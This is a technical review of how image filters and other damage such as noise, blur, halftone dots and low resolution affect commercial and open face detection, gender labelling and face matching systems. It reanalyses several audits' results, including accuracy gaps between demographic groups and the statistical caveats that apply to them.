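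On the Casual Conversations frames, errors across all corruptions rose from 7.8 per cent in bright scenes to 12.5 per cent in dim ones, with a large part of the increase under noise and some kinds of weather. By contrast, darkening hardly affected Facebook, perhaps because it was applied after any noise was already in the picture. Darkening a finished photograph reduces the contrast of the face and any grain together, and a detector can restore both by stretching the contrast. When a filter adds noise to a photograph that is already dark, the noise keeps its full strength while the face has little contrast, so stretching amplifies the noise as well. The benchmark does not investigate causes, so this explanation is a conjecture.

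Both versions also compare demographic groups and find, for example, more errors on older people.

### FARFace in 2024

Jaiswal and colleagues named their 2024 collection of cricketers' portraits FARFace. Besides RGB noise at 0.3 and 0.5, they tested the spread filter, greyscale conversion, and blue masks that a program painted over the nose and mouth. They asked Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ for each person's gender, so the results concern face analysis.

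The table gives the same four-group average as the earlier figures for RGB noise.

| Service | No filter | Greyscale | Spread | Painted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94% | 94% | 93% | 83% |
| Face++ | 88% | 84% | 86% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 96% | 95% | 93% | 49% |

Greyscale and spread lowered scores by at most about three points, while RGB noise at 0.5 lowered them by between 20 and 45. The small effect of spread agrees with the earlier audit, but the paper doesn't give the distance setting, so this result can't be plotted against filter strength.

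The services could label most faces in greyscale, so the coloured speckle in RGB noise probably matters less than the grain in brightness. Converting pictures to grey might also be a simple defence, because independent noise in the three channels partly cancels. The greyscale set includes 735 extra portraits that were already grey when the researchers collected them, so differences of about a point from the unfiltered set may come from the photographs rather than the loss of colour.

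Three strengths of RGB noise, counting the unfiltered portraits as zero, are enough to estimate how much noise causes a given loss. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a loss of ten percentage points at a setting of about 0.20 for Face++, 0.32 for Microsoft and 0.36 for Amazon. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because all three curves get steeper as the noise increases. The Face++ estimate is especially rough because it falls in the wide gap between 0 and 0.3.

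Microsoft's sharp drop in accuracy with painted masks may reflect missed faces, wrong labels or both. The paper includes no detection counts, so readers cannot tell which. The same problem affects the noise results. With RGB noise at 0.5, Face++ labelled only 38 per cent of the whole collection correctly. Men make up 86 per cent of the collection, so labelling everyone a man would have achieved that accuracy.

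That imbalance also distorts a comparison with open software. Jaiswal and colleagues report that DeepFace, a free program, had the highest overall accuracy of all the systems at a noise setting of 0.5. Its results for each group work out to about 87 per cent accuracy for the whole collection, hardly better than calling everyone a man. DeepFace nearly did that, labelling practically all the men correctly but only about one woman in ten. Its score barely fell as the noise increased because most of its answers were already "man" on the clean portraits. A flat curve can therefore mean that a system gives the same answer regardless of the picture, and a tester can check for this by plotting each label separately.

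The paper's references to the three services date from April 2023, shortly before Microsoft's deadline for existing customers to stop using gender prediction. Its Microsoft figures therefore probably come from the last months in which gender prediction was generally available.

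## Whether filters widen accuracy gaps between groups

An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the group a service handles best and the one it handles worst. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal and colleagues divided their pictures by gender and ethnicity and found that filters widened most of the gaps in gender labelling, some by more than 60 percentage points. The gaps seem to have widened both because services missed more faces in some groups than in others and because they became more likely to choose one gender when the picture was unclear.

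### The gaps in *Two-Face*

The audit compares four groups in CelebSET, 14 in the FairFace sample and eight in the Chicago portraits. The table shows gender gaps in percentage points. For FairFace and the Chicago portraits, each gap is shown under the filter that widened it most. For CelebSET, the gaps are shown under RGB noise.

| Pictures and filter | Service | Gap before | Gap after | Best group after | Worst group after |
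|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET, RGB noise | Amazon | 1 | 1.75 | White men | Black men and women |
| | Face++ | 2.5 | 22.75 | White women | Black men |
| | Microsoft | 1 | 36.25 | White women | Black men and women |
| FairFace, RGB noise | Amazon | 10 | 73.6 | East Asian women | East Asian men |
| | Face++ | 15.8 | 30.6 | Latina women | Black men |
| | Microsoft | 20.2 | 30.6 | Southeast Asian women | Black men |
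| Chicago portraits, newsprint | Amazon | 7.69 | 71.82 | White women | Black men |
| | Face++ | 21.25 | 93.27 | Latino men | Black women |
| | Microsoft | 0.96 | 11.54 | Black men, Latina women | Black women |

The paper's text gives the same 73.6-point gap for Amazon but lists Latina women, not East Asian women, as the group with the highest accuracy.

Black men or women come last in eight of the nine rows. For Microsoft on FairFace, Black men come last for both gender and age, with and without each filter, which would be very unlikely by chance among 14 groups. The paper also claims that the gender gaps on FairFace all fall on Asian, Indian or Black people. This broader claim is weaker because those labels cover eight of the 14 groups, so a worst group picked at random would fit more than half the time.

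The spread filter also widened gaps, although it barely changed overall accuracy. Face++ still labelled 92 per cent of the filtered celebrity pictures correctly, but its accuracy gap between groups rose from 2.5 to 17.5 points, and it was least accurate on Black men. Black men therefore accounted for at least 70 of its roughly 128 errors, though they make up a quarter of the set.

### Missed faces behind Microsoft's gap

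Microsoft found only 43 per cent of the celebrity faces under RGB noise, and misses count as errors. Finding fewer Black faces accounts for at least 15 points of the 36-point gap. If Microsoft had found the same share of every group, white women could have scored at most 43 per cent, and Black celebrities would have scored about 21 per cent even if Microsoft had guessed their gender at random. The gap would then have been no more than about 21 points.

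The true share is probably much higher, because Microsoft correctly labelled 92 per cent of the faces it found in the noisy FairFace pictures. If it did about as well on the celebrities, it found and correctly labelled roughly 57 to 66 per cent of the white women and 21 to 30 per cent of the Black men and women. The exact figures can't be calculated because the audit doesn't report detections by group.

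### One label for unclear pictures

Amazon detected the face in every newsprint portrait in the main Chicago set, so missed faces cannot explain its accuracy gap on those images. Amazon made most of its errors on men, while Face++ made most of its errors on women.

The groups are small enough that many of the published percentages can be converted back into counts. Amazon's gap of 71.82 points is possible only if it correctly labelled 84 of 90 white women and 20 of 93 Black men. Face++'s gap of 93.27 points means it correctly labelled at least 49 of 52 Latino men and at most 7 of 104 Black women.

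Jaiswal and colleagues report the same reversal in the two extension sets, where they compare only men and women. They do not state how many men and women each set contains, but the unfiltered results imply 26 men and 62 women in the multiracial set, and 90 men and 52 women in the New Delhi set. With those sizes, the newsprint gaps correspond to the following counts of correct labels.

| Portraits | Amazon, men | Amazon, women | Face++, men | Face++, women |
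|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiracial | 4 of 26 | 49 of 62 | 18 of 26 | 0 of 62 |
| New Delhi | 29 of 90 | 47 of 52 | 67 of 90 | 6 of 52 |

(Amazon's loss on the multiracial set comes to 37.5 points, slightly less than the 40 that the paper states.)

Amazon seems to have labelled most newsprint faces as women, and Face++ seems to have labelled nearly all of those it found as men. Amazon got only 4 of 26 men right and Face++ none of 62 women, whereas guessing would get about half of each gender right. Face++ found 71 per cent of the main newsprint portraits, so labelling nearly all of them as men would give an accuracy on men close to the 69 and 74 per cent it scored in the two smaller sets.

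A gender classifier typically reduces a face to a score and compares it with a cut-off. If a filter pushes everyone's score in the same direction, it could easily move faces of one gender to the wrong side of the cut-off while results for the other look unaffected. This explanation is an inference from the tables.

RGB noise shows such a shift more clearly. On the unfiltered multiracial portraits, Face++ labelled all 26 men and 54 of the 62 women correctly. With noise, the counts that best fit the paper are 20 men and 60 women correct. The total stayed at 80 out of 88, but a 13-point gap against women became a 20-point gap against men. In the main set, with the same filter, Face++ labelled every white, Latina and Asian woman correctly but got 24 of the 93 white men wrong.

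The direction of the shift depends on both the service and the filter. Noise shifted Face++'s predictions towards "woman", and newsprint shifted them towards "man". In the 2024 audit by Jaiswal and colleagues, the same RGB noise shifted the predictions of two free programs in opposite directions. DeepFace's shifted further towards "man", and its accuracy on women from the Global South fell from 26 to 3 per cent at a setting of 0.5. Libfaceid's shifted towards "woman", and its accuracy on people from the Global North rose from 30 to 69 per cent for women and fell from 97 to 78 per cent for men.

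Amazon's result on FairFace also looks like a shift towards "woman", since its accuracy in the table is highest for East Asian women and lowest for East Asian men. But on the cricketers' portraits, at the same noise setting, Amazon was about six points more accurate on men than on women, which would not happen if the system always fell back on "woman" under noise.

A confusion matrix for each filter and ethnic group would show whether the filter biases a service towards one gender label. It would have rows for men and women, and columns for faces labelled a man, labelled a woman, and not found. If the filter biases the service towards "woman", the share of found faces given that label should be higher in both rows than in the matrix for unfiltered images. If noise only makes labelling less reliable, more men should be labelled women and more women labelled men. Confidence scores would help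 explain any bias. Low scores would suggest that the service falls back on one label when the evidence is weak, while high scores would suggest that it treats the filter's dots or grain as a sign of gender.

The largest gaps are poor measures of racial bias until someone publishes those matrices. Amazon's 71.82-point gap is between white women and Black men, and a tendency to answer "woman" would produce a large gap between those groups even if ethnicity made no difference. Comparing Black men with white men under the same filter would separate the two effects, but *Two-Face* does not publish that comparison.

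### Why gaps can shrink as a service fails

On CelebSET, RGB noise reduced Amazon's gap in age accuracy from 19.25 to 1.25 points. Amazon found only 20 faces in the noisy pictures, so the gap could not have exceeded 5 points, even if all 20 were in one group of 400 pictures and Amazon had estimated their ages correctly. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the smaller age gaps under noise mostly to the general collapse in accuracy.

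Gaps are also small when a service gets almost everything right, so they tend to be largest at intermediate accuracy. Suppose the odds of a correct label (correct answers divided by wrong ones) are always three times as high for one group as for another. When the first group scores 99 per cent, the second scores 97. When the first scores 75, the second scores 50, and when the first scores 3, the second scores 1. The gap goes from 2 points to 25 and back to 2, although the ratio between the groups' odds stays the same.

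Microsoft's celebrity results may partly follow this pattern. It made few errors on the unfiltered pictures, an estimated one in each white group and five in each Black group, so the odds of a correct label were about five times as high for white celebrities. Under noise, the estimated shares above give white women odds nearly five times as high as those of Black celebrities, so the disparity hardly changed on this measure. However, the unfiltered ratio is based on about a dozen errors and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The gap in percentage points also still matters to the people affected. Under noise, Microsoft correctly labelled 145 more pictures of white women than of Black women, out of 400 each.

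### How chance inflates the gap

The best-minus-worst gap is never negative, and it grows with the number of groups even when a service treats them all alike. With many groups, one is likely to get lucky and another unlucky. If k groups of n independent pictures share the same true accuracy p, the gap to expect from chance is roughly

d × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where d is about 2.06 for four groups, 2.85 for eight and 3.41 for 14.

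When estimating age on the noisy FairFace pictures, Face++ had an accuracy of 6.7 per cent, with a gap of 6.4 points between groups. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.8 points across 14 groups of 500, so it could account for more than half of the reported gap.

Amazon's Chicago results show how far the small and large gaps can be trusted. On the unfiltered portraits, it labelled all 52 Latino men and 96 of 104 Black women correctly, a gap of 7.7 points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method because the scores are close to 100, are 93 to 100 per cent for the men and 86 to 96 per cent for the women. Newcombe's method combines these into an interval for the difference, which runs from just below zero to 14.5 points. This interval overstates the evidence for a real gap because it ignores that these groups were picked as the best and worst of eight. If Amazon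 were equally accurate on all eight groups, at its overall rate of 97 per cent, chance would still produce a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst.

With newsprint, the intervals for accuracy are 86 to 97 per cent for the white women and 14 to 31 per cent for the Black men. The difference is 71.8 points, with an interval of 60 to 80. No correction for choosing the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy would bring that near zero.

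The CelebSET results need more caution because each group has only 20 people. The margin of error on Microsoft's 36-point gap would be about 6 points if the 400 pictures in a group were independent, and about 29 points if all 20 pictures of a person always gave the same result. The actual margin is between the two, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

### Which faces detectors lose

Dooley and colleagues measured how much 15 kinds of image damage changed the output of six face detectors. The output was less stable for masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and photo collection, and less stable for feminine-presenting people in four. The remaining combination showed no difference. The output was least stable for the oldest group in every collection.

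Only the Casual Conversations frames came with ratings of skin type and lighting. All six detectors were less stable on darker skin, and all but YOLO5Face were less stable in dim light. The difference between skin types was largest among the youngest adults and especially large for men aged 19 to 45, but it fell to zero in dim scenes.

In their earlier test of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Dooley and colleagues give the size of the age, gender and skin-type effects, each on one collection:

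- The two oldest groups in Adience had about 25 per cent more errors than the two youngest.
- Masculine-presenting people in MIAP had 20 per cent more errors than feminine-presenting people.
- People with darker skin in the Casual Conversations frames had about 25 per cent more errors than people with lighter skin.

These increases are relative, so they look much larger than they are when compared with the gaps in *Two-Face*. The services' errors averaged about 9 per cent on the Casual Conversations frames, where 25 per cent more errors would mean roughly 10 per cent instead of 8. The benchmark averages over mild and severe damage, and it compares whole categories rather than the best and worst of many small groups. Its samples are also large enough to detect small differences that *Two-Face* could not.

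### Women from the Global South

The 2024 audit by Jaiswal and colleagues groups cricketers from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and compares them with cricketers from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, grouped as the Global South. On the unfiltered portraits, all three services labelled men from both regions almost perfectly. For women from the Global South, accuracy was 82 per cent at Amazon, 88 per cent at Microsoft and 61 per cent at Face++.

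The next table shows how many points lower the services scored on women from the Global South than on women from the Global North.

| RGB noise | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 28 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Noise steadily widened Amazon's accuracy gap and narrowed Face++'s. Microsoft's gap widened and then narrowed, as expected if the gap is largest at middling accuracy. Women from the Global South were the disadvantaged group throughout.

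Men did not show the same regional pattern. At 0.5, Amazon scored 78 per cent on men from both regions, while Face++ scored 46 per cent on men from the Global South and 24 per cent on men from the Global North. The audit uses region as a rough proxy for skin tone and does not rate individual faces, so it cannot separate the effect of skin tone from that of face shape, hair or the style of each country's portraits.

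### Why the studies disagree about gender

Dooley and colleagues mostly find a disadvantage for men, tests on the cricketers' portraits mostly show one for women, and *Two-Face* reports examples of both. These results can all be correct because the studies measure different things.

The same service can appear biased against men on one task and against women on another. Suppose that it detects 80 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women in noisy pictures, then labels the gender of 99 per cent of the detected men and 80 per cent of the detected women correctly. Its detection rate is lower for men, but its gender accuracy over all the pictures is lower for women, at 72 per cent compared with 79 per cent for men.

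Microsoft's unfiltered results in *Two-Face* follow this pattern. On FairFace, where nearly all of its errors were missed faces, it was least accurate for Black men. On the Chicago portraits, it found every face, and its one wrong label in 597 pictures was on a Black woman. With RGB noise it mislabelled 5 Black women, and with newsprint it mislabelled 12.

Which group appears worse off also depends on the metric. Dooley and colleagues compare each damaged picture with the service's own output for the clean one, while the other two audits compare it with the person's recorded gender. These approaches support opposite conclusions about Face++'s results for cricketers from the Global South. At a noise setting of 0.3, it scored 78 per cent on men and 69 per cent on women, so women were worse off. Compared with the unfiltered portraits, though, men had lost 22 points and women had gained 8, so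 the change alone would suggest that noise harmed men.

That gain is further evidence that the labels shifted. Noise rarely helps a service find more faces, so Face++ must have changed some wrong "man" labels to "woman".

The gender result also depends on the photo collection. In their 2021 test, Dooley and colleagues found fewer errors on masculine-presenting people in UTKFace, the reverse of the result in the other collections. UTKFace also showed the smallest gender differences in 2022. An audit using only UTKFace would have missed or reversed their main finding on gender.

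### Proposed causes

Dooley and colleagues suggest brightness as one reason for the difference between skin types, since photography has long favoured lighter skin. Neither version of their benchmark includes an experiment that could separate the possible causes.

Clipping in the RGB filter could add to this difference, depending on whether the filter was switched to work in linear light or on the stored pixel values. *Two-Face* doesn't report which was used. At a setting of 0.5 in linear light, skin with a brightness of 0.30 keeps about 62 per cent of its local contrast, and skin with a brightness of 0.70 keeps about 95 per cent. On the stored pixel values, both keep about 88 per cent.

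Lost contrast could help explain why Microsoft found fewer Black celebrities in the noisy pictures. It does not explain why Amazon did worst on East Asian men, or why Face++ did worst on white men in the noisy Chicago portraits. The difference between skin types disappears in dim scenes, but this evidence is ambiguous because dim light puts every face in the dark range, where detail is hard to recover. A direct test would brighten and darken the same portraits before adding noise, but nobody has published one for these services.

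Jaiswal and colleagues produced greyscale portraits to remove skin tone, but greyscale removes only colour, so dark skin still appears darker than light skin. The accuracy gap between men and women changed little at Amazon (from 8.7 to 7.6 points) and Microsoft (from 5.9 to 7.0), and grew at Face++ from 21 to 27. Colour is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gender gap, but the test does not measure the effect of brightness.

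The researchers partly tested the effect of training data by briefly retraining DeepFace, which is not a commercial service, on 16 unfiltered portraits, one man and one woman from each country. On separate test pictures, accuracy on women from the Global South rose from 30 to 89 per cent without a filter, and from 16 to 66 per cent with RGB noise at 0.3. Retraining on noisy portraits instead raised accuracy on the noisy test pictures to 79 per cent.

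The experiment shows that a little balanced data can greatly reduce a gap, but it does not show that unbalanced data caused the gap. Sixteen pictures are hardly enough to teach a program what women in four countries look like. The retraining more likely moved the boundary between the program's two labels, as Jaiswal and colleagues also suggest. Accuracy on men from the Global South fell from 100 to 91 per cent on the unfiltered pictures, which is consistent with this explanation. After every version of the retraining, accuracy was still lower on women from the Global South than on women from the Global North. The commercial suppliers do not disclose their training data, which rules out the same experiment on their services.

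Dooley and colleagues suggest that head size may explain why masculine-presenting people are at a disadvantage in detection. Longer hair may make a feminine-presenting person's head take up more of the picture, which would make it easier to find. They could not test this because their data covers only the face. A follow-up study could outline the head and hair in a sample of the photographs and check whether the gender difference disappears among heads of equal size. Covering the hair in the same portraits would be a stronger test because it would leave the face and its size unchanged.

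## Face matching, real prints and repairs

The filter audits measured face detection and face analysis, so they do not give an error rate for identifying people. Whether a service labels the gender in a noisy portrait correctly does not show whether it can match the portrait to the person's passport photo. Evidence on matching comes mainly from open models, plus one test of three Chinese commercial services. None of these tests used GIMP's filters, but several used the same kinds of noise and blur.

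### Matching under noise, blur and low resolution

A matching model compares two photographs by their features, the numbers it computes from each face. If the features are g(a) and g(b), the model reports that the photographs show the same person when the inner product ⟨g(a), g(b)⟩ exceeds a threshold κ. Damage to one photograph shifts its features, usually away from those of other pictures of that person. Lowering κ would recover some of the lost matches, but would also match more photographs of different people.

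Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, tested four open models on MORPH, a collection of more than 54,000 photographs of about 13,000 people, taken under controlled conditions. They distorted one picture in each pair and left the other clean, which resembles searching for a filtered social-media photo in a gallery of good portraits. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of pairs showing different people.

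They call the resulting score accuracy, but it sometimes falls below 4 per cent. Half of the pairs show different people, so a model that rejects 99 per cent of those pairs has an ordinary accuracy of at least 49.5 per cent. The scores must therefore be the share of same-person pairs that the model accepted. The table gives this share for men and then for women.

| Damage to one picture | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
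|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 99.8% | 99.9% / 99.7% | 97.9% / 92.0% | 98.3% / 93.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 40 of 255 | 99.6% / 98.5% | 94.1% / 90.7% | 89.9% / 84.5% | 79.4% / 73.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 9% of pixels | 98.3% / 94.0% | 3.7% / 3.7% | 71.0% / 58.3% | 55.6% / 35.7% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 4 pixels | 84.7% / 72.3% | 81.1% / 63.5% | 50.6% / 35.6% | 52.3% / 33.8% |
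| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 99.7% / 98.6% | 69.4% / 62.0% | 82.9% / 65.8% | 81.4% / 67.9% |
| Reduced to 28 × 28 pixels | 98.9% / 95.2% | 9.6% / 13.9% | 65.1% / 44.5% | 63.8% / 45.3% |

The Gaussian noise corresponds to a GIMP RGB noise setting of about 0.31, and all four models still accepted most of the matching pairs with it. The salt-and-pepper noise has almost the same standard deviation in a mid-grey area (0.15 compared with 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it left ArcFace almost unable to match faces. Noise with a similar standard deviation can therefore do much more harm. This may be partly because salt-and-pepper noise turns whole pixels black or white, while the Gaussian noise's independent errors in the three colour channels partly cancel.

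The choice of model matters as much as the damage. At 28 by 28 pixels, LightCNN-29 accepted at least 95 per cent of the matching pairs, while ArcFace accepted at most 14 per cent. The small pictures still contained enough information to match most of these people, so ArcFace's failure does not mean the faces had become unidentifiable.

Every model accepted fewer matching pairs of women than of men on clean pictures, and most of the gaps widened with damage. ResNet50's gap grew from 5 to 20 percentage points under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise in the table. But its odds of accepting a matching pair were about four times as high for men as for women on clean pictures, and just over twice as high under that noise. As with gender labels, the gap in points widened partly because the scores moved towards the middle of the scale.

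Majumdar and colleagues found that blur, salt-and-pepper noise and brightening harmed matching more for people with lighter skin, the reverse of the usual pattern in detection tests. Clipping could explain the brightening result. Multiplying by 1.5 pushes a skin tone of 0.70 past the maximum and erases its detail, while a tone of 0.30 rises only to 0.45 and keeps its detail. At that factor, ResNet50 accepted 28 per cent of matching pairs for lighter-skinned people and 79 per cent for darker-skinned people.

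These scores come from comparing pairs, and searching a large gallery is much harder. A threshold that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of strangers would return about 10,000 of them from a gallery of a million people. A search system needs a stricter threshold, which would also reject more of the damaged pictures.

### Nineteen open models and three services

In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 20 kinds of image damage at five severities each. Their main results use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs with a standard list of 6,000 pairs. Half of the pairs show the same person, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. They located and aligned the faces before adding the damage, so the open models' scores measure only matching, not the ability to find a face in a noisy picture.

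The Gaussian noise has standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38, equivalent to GIMP settings from 0.16 to 0.76. The two strongest levels are close to the settings of 0.5 and 0.8 in *Two-Face*. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 19 models, averaged over the five severities.

| Damage | AdaFace | ArcFace | TopoFR | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.7% | 93.2% | 82.2% | 73.1% |
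| Shot noise | 86.7% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 70.2% |
| Defocus blur | 87.3% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Pixelation | 99.8% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| JPEG compression | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on clean pictures was a poor guide to accuracy under noise. TopoFR, published in 2024, was among the best on clean pictures but fell well behind ArcFace, from 2019, on noisy ones. The ranking also depended on the strength of the noise. At the mildest level of Gaussian noise, AdaFace scored 99.7 per cent and ArcFace 98.9, but over the other four levels ArcFace averaged about 92 per cent and AdaFace 85.

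ArcFace was among the most noise-resistant models here but the weakest of four against salt-and-pepper noise in the MORPH test. ArcFace is a training method, so the two teams may have tested quite different models. Their test designs also differed. Kang and colleagues apparently damaged both pictures in each pair. Similar damage may shift both sets of features in the same direction and keep them close together, which would make their test easier than matching a noisy photo to a clean one.

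They also tested the commercial face matching services of Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), iFLYTEK (a Chinese AI company) and Tencent. Under noise, these services often found no face and so returned no answer. The next table gives the share of pairs for which each service returned no answer, followed by its accuracy on the rest.

| Damage | Aliyun | iFLYTEK | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 99.7% | 0% / 98.0% | 0% / 99.8% |
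| Gaussian noise | 90.0% / 99.2% | 71.8% / 91.7% | 48.9% / 95.9% |
| Shot noise | 93.7% / 97.1% | 84.8% / 88.0% | 63.1% / 93.6% |
| Defocus blur | 9.6% / 98.6% | 1.2% / 88.6% | 5.6% / 96.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0.5% / 99.7% | 0.0% / 96.3% | 0.1% / 99.6% |

If refusals count as errors, Aliyun's accuracy under Gaussian noise is 10 per cent, far below guessing. Almost all of that loss comes from refusals rather than wrong answers about identity. At these three services, noise mostly caused face detection to fail, as it did at Microsoft and Face++ in *Two-Face*.

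The share of missed faces may be lower than the share of refused pairs. If both pictures are noisy and a service refuses a pair when it misses either face, Tencent's refusal rate of 48.9 per cent corresponds to missing about 29 per cent of the faces. This conversion is uncertain because the paper describes the figure as a share of images in one place and a share of samples in another.

Aliyun's 99.2 per cent accuracy covers only the pairs it accepted, which were a tenth of those with Gaussian noise. That is equivalent to half the pairs at one of the five severities. If Aliyun accepted mainly the pairs with the mildest noise, the figure mainly measures its accuracy on slightly grainy pictures.

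Kang and colleagues rank Tencent first for accuracy on accepted pairs, but only because they entered Aliyun's accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise as zero. Aliyun refused every pair with that noise, so there were no accepted pairs to score. Over the other 19 kinds of damage, Aliyun averages 99.2 per cent, Tencent 98.1 and iFLYTEK 93.2.

Another problem is that the salt-and-pepper densities listed in the paper, from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of pixels, are almost certainly wrong. At the lowest density, a picture of 250 by 250 pixels would have about six altered pixels, which could hardly make a service refuse every pair. Without the correct densities, nobody can compare these results with other noise tests by strength.

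A small extra experiment suggests that some general-purpose AI models that accept images might do better. Kang and colleagues asked four of them whether two damaged pictures showed the same person. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 98.98 per cent correctly and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus 87.76 per cent, while two open models scored about 50 per cent. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 98, so the test probably used only 98 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 94 to nearly 100 per cent. The result is promising for a model not built for face matching, but the sample is too small to compare it with the specialised models by type and strength of damage.

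### Making one test set work for many systems

A fixed set of damaged pictures takes few resources to run, but its scores may reflect quirks of the systems its makers had in mind. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, describe a way to choose the pictures so that the scores carry over to new systems.

They start from worst-case robustness. For a pair of faces x with the correct answer y, a system h is robust if no altered pair x′ within a permitted distance ε makes it answer wrongly. Its overall robustness is the probability

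P(there is no x′ with d(x, x′) < ε and h(x′) ≠ y),

where d measures the size of the alteration. Estimating this probability normally requires a separate search for harmful alterations on every system and every picture.

Their test set, RobFace, does that search in advance. They generate altered faces that tend to fool several systems, then select a combination whose scores correlate strongly with the results of the slow searches. They make the selection with one group of systems and check it on others. A tester then only has to run the finished set, which they report is more than 200 times faster than existing methods. The alterations include accessories, natural transformations and small pixel changes. Testers can also vary the set with a secret random seed, so that a supplier cannot just train its system on the published pictures.

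The same selection step could improve a filter test. If every service matches 60 of 100 noisy portraits and no service matches another 30, only the remaining 10 distinguish between services. An auditor could filter a large collection of portraits, test open models on it, and keep the portraits and filter strengths that best predict results on models not used in the selection.

Using such a set to test commercial services presents two obstacles. First, a strong correlation means that the test ranks systems in roughly the right order, but the test score can still differ from the error rate on ordinary noisy photographs. Second, commercial services fail mostly at detection, so a set selected on models that receive aligned faces would miss their main weakness. The auditor would have to select pictures using complete systems, including their detectors.

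### Real prints and scans

In 2011, Bourlai, Ross and Jain published *Restoring Degraded Face Images*, a study of face matching with photographs from passports, printers, scanners and fax machines. They built a database of these photographs and developed a way to remove the noise before matching, which improved the results. The study shows that the problem exists outside simulations, but it predates today's neural-network matchers. Neither of the newer matching tests includes halftone dots or scanned photographs.

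Kang and colleagues printed a face on paper as one of five masks for another person to wear in front of a camera. The other four were made of sandstone, paper pulp or silicone. They found that damage to the pictures affected masks differently from real faces, and that the difference depended on the mask's material. This is more relevant to detecting disguises than to matching faces in an old newspaper.

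One difference between GIMP's newsprint filter and a real newspaper scan is scale. Newspapers commonly print about 85 rows of dots per inch. At that spacing, a face 20 to 40 dots across, as in the filtered Chicago portraits, would be 6 to 12 millimetres wide. Giving each dot 20 pixels, as the filter did, would require a scan at 1,700 pixels per inch, whereas an ordinary scan at 300 gives each dot about 3.5 pixels. The filtered portraits in *Two-Face* therefore resemble extreme enlargements of tiny pictures. A larger portrait in the same newspaper would have many more dots across the face.

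The scanner also changes the dots. Its lens blurs them, and each pixel collects light from a small patch of paper, so black dots on white paper turn into shades of grey. This removes some of the sharp edges that the filter leaves. If the scan is too coarse, the dots and the pixel grid can interfere and produce moiré, a pattern of broad bands. For example, scanning 85 rows of dots per inch at 100 pixels per inch can create 15 bands per inch, or one about every seven pixels. On a small face, bands that wide could harm matching more than the original dots.

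Colour printing uses a grid of dots for each ink, and printers normally set each grid at a different angle. *Two-Face* used 75 degrees for all of them. Ink also spreads into the paper and darkens the middle tones, and text on the back of the page may show through. A standard fax machine transmits every point as either black or white, so a fax lacks the greys of a scan. In that respect, the newsprint filter resembles a fax more than a scan.

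The matching tests allow a rough guess about which of these steps matter. JPEG compression barely affected the open models or the three services, even at the strongest level, a quality setting of 7. Defocus blur lowered the accuracy of the four models in the table by roughly 11 to 18 points. The effect of the dots themselves is unknown because the tests didn't include printed or simulated dots. A direct experiment would print the same portraits at several sizes, scan them at several resolutions, and compare each scan with both the original file and a newsprint version with the same number of dots across the face.

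### Camera noise

RGB noise imitates camera noise more closely than the newsprint filter imitates real print, but camera noise varies with brightness. Light arrives in separate photons, and the random variation in their number grows with the square root of the brightness. Bright areas therefore have more noise than dark ones, though less relative to their brightness. *OODFace* simulates this effect, called shot noise. At its strongest level, full brightness corresponds to an average of only three photons, so the standard deviation before clipping is 0.18 for a pixel at 0.10 and 0.41 for one at 0.50. GIMP's RGB noise filter, in its ordinary mode, adds the same amount of noise to both pixels.

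The three services refused more pairs under shot noise than under Gaussian noise, and the open models in the table did slightly worse. The severity levels for the two types of noise are not equal in strength, so this does not prove that shot noise is inherently harder. The results do suggest that the failures seen under Gaussian noise, which is independent of brightness, also occur under noise that depends on it.

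Most camera sensors measure one colour at each pixel, and the camera then fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads each error over a small area. The camera may also smooth the picture before compressing it. Neighbouring errors in the finished photo are therefore correlated, so averaging a block of k by k pixels reduces the noise by less than the factor of k that applies to RGB noise. A large face would have less of an advantage under real camera noise than under the filter, while in-camera smoothing could already have blurred a small one.

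### Removing the dots, and what it costs

Halftone dots are easier to remove than random noise because they are evenly spaced. Averaging over a window exactly one cell wide cancels the pattern wherever the tone is uniform. The result has about one independent value per cell, so a face 600 pixels wide with 20-pixel cells keeps about as much detail as a face 30 pixels wide.

That is close to the smallest sizes in the MORPH test. At 32 by 32 pixels, LightCNN-29 still accepted nearly all matching pairs, while ArcFace accepted fewer than 70 per cent. Removing the dots might therefore make a newsprint portrait usable with one matcher but not another. The comparison is optimistic because averaging does not correct the filter's errors in tone.

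Gaussian blur is a gentler alternative to a fixed window. A blur with standard deviation s reduces a repeating pattern of period w to

exp(−2π²s²/w²)

of its original contrast. With 20-pixel cells and a blur of 8 pixels, about 4 per cent of the basic dot pattern remains. Facial detail that repeats every 40 pixels keeps 45 per cent of its contrast, and detail at 100 pixels keeps 88 per cent. The eyes and mouth survive, but the blur weakens wrinkles, eyelids and the edges of the lips.

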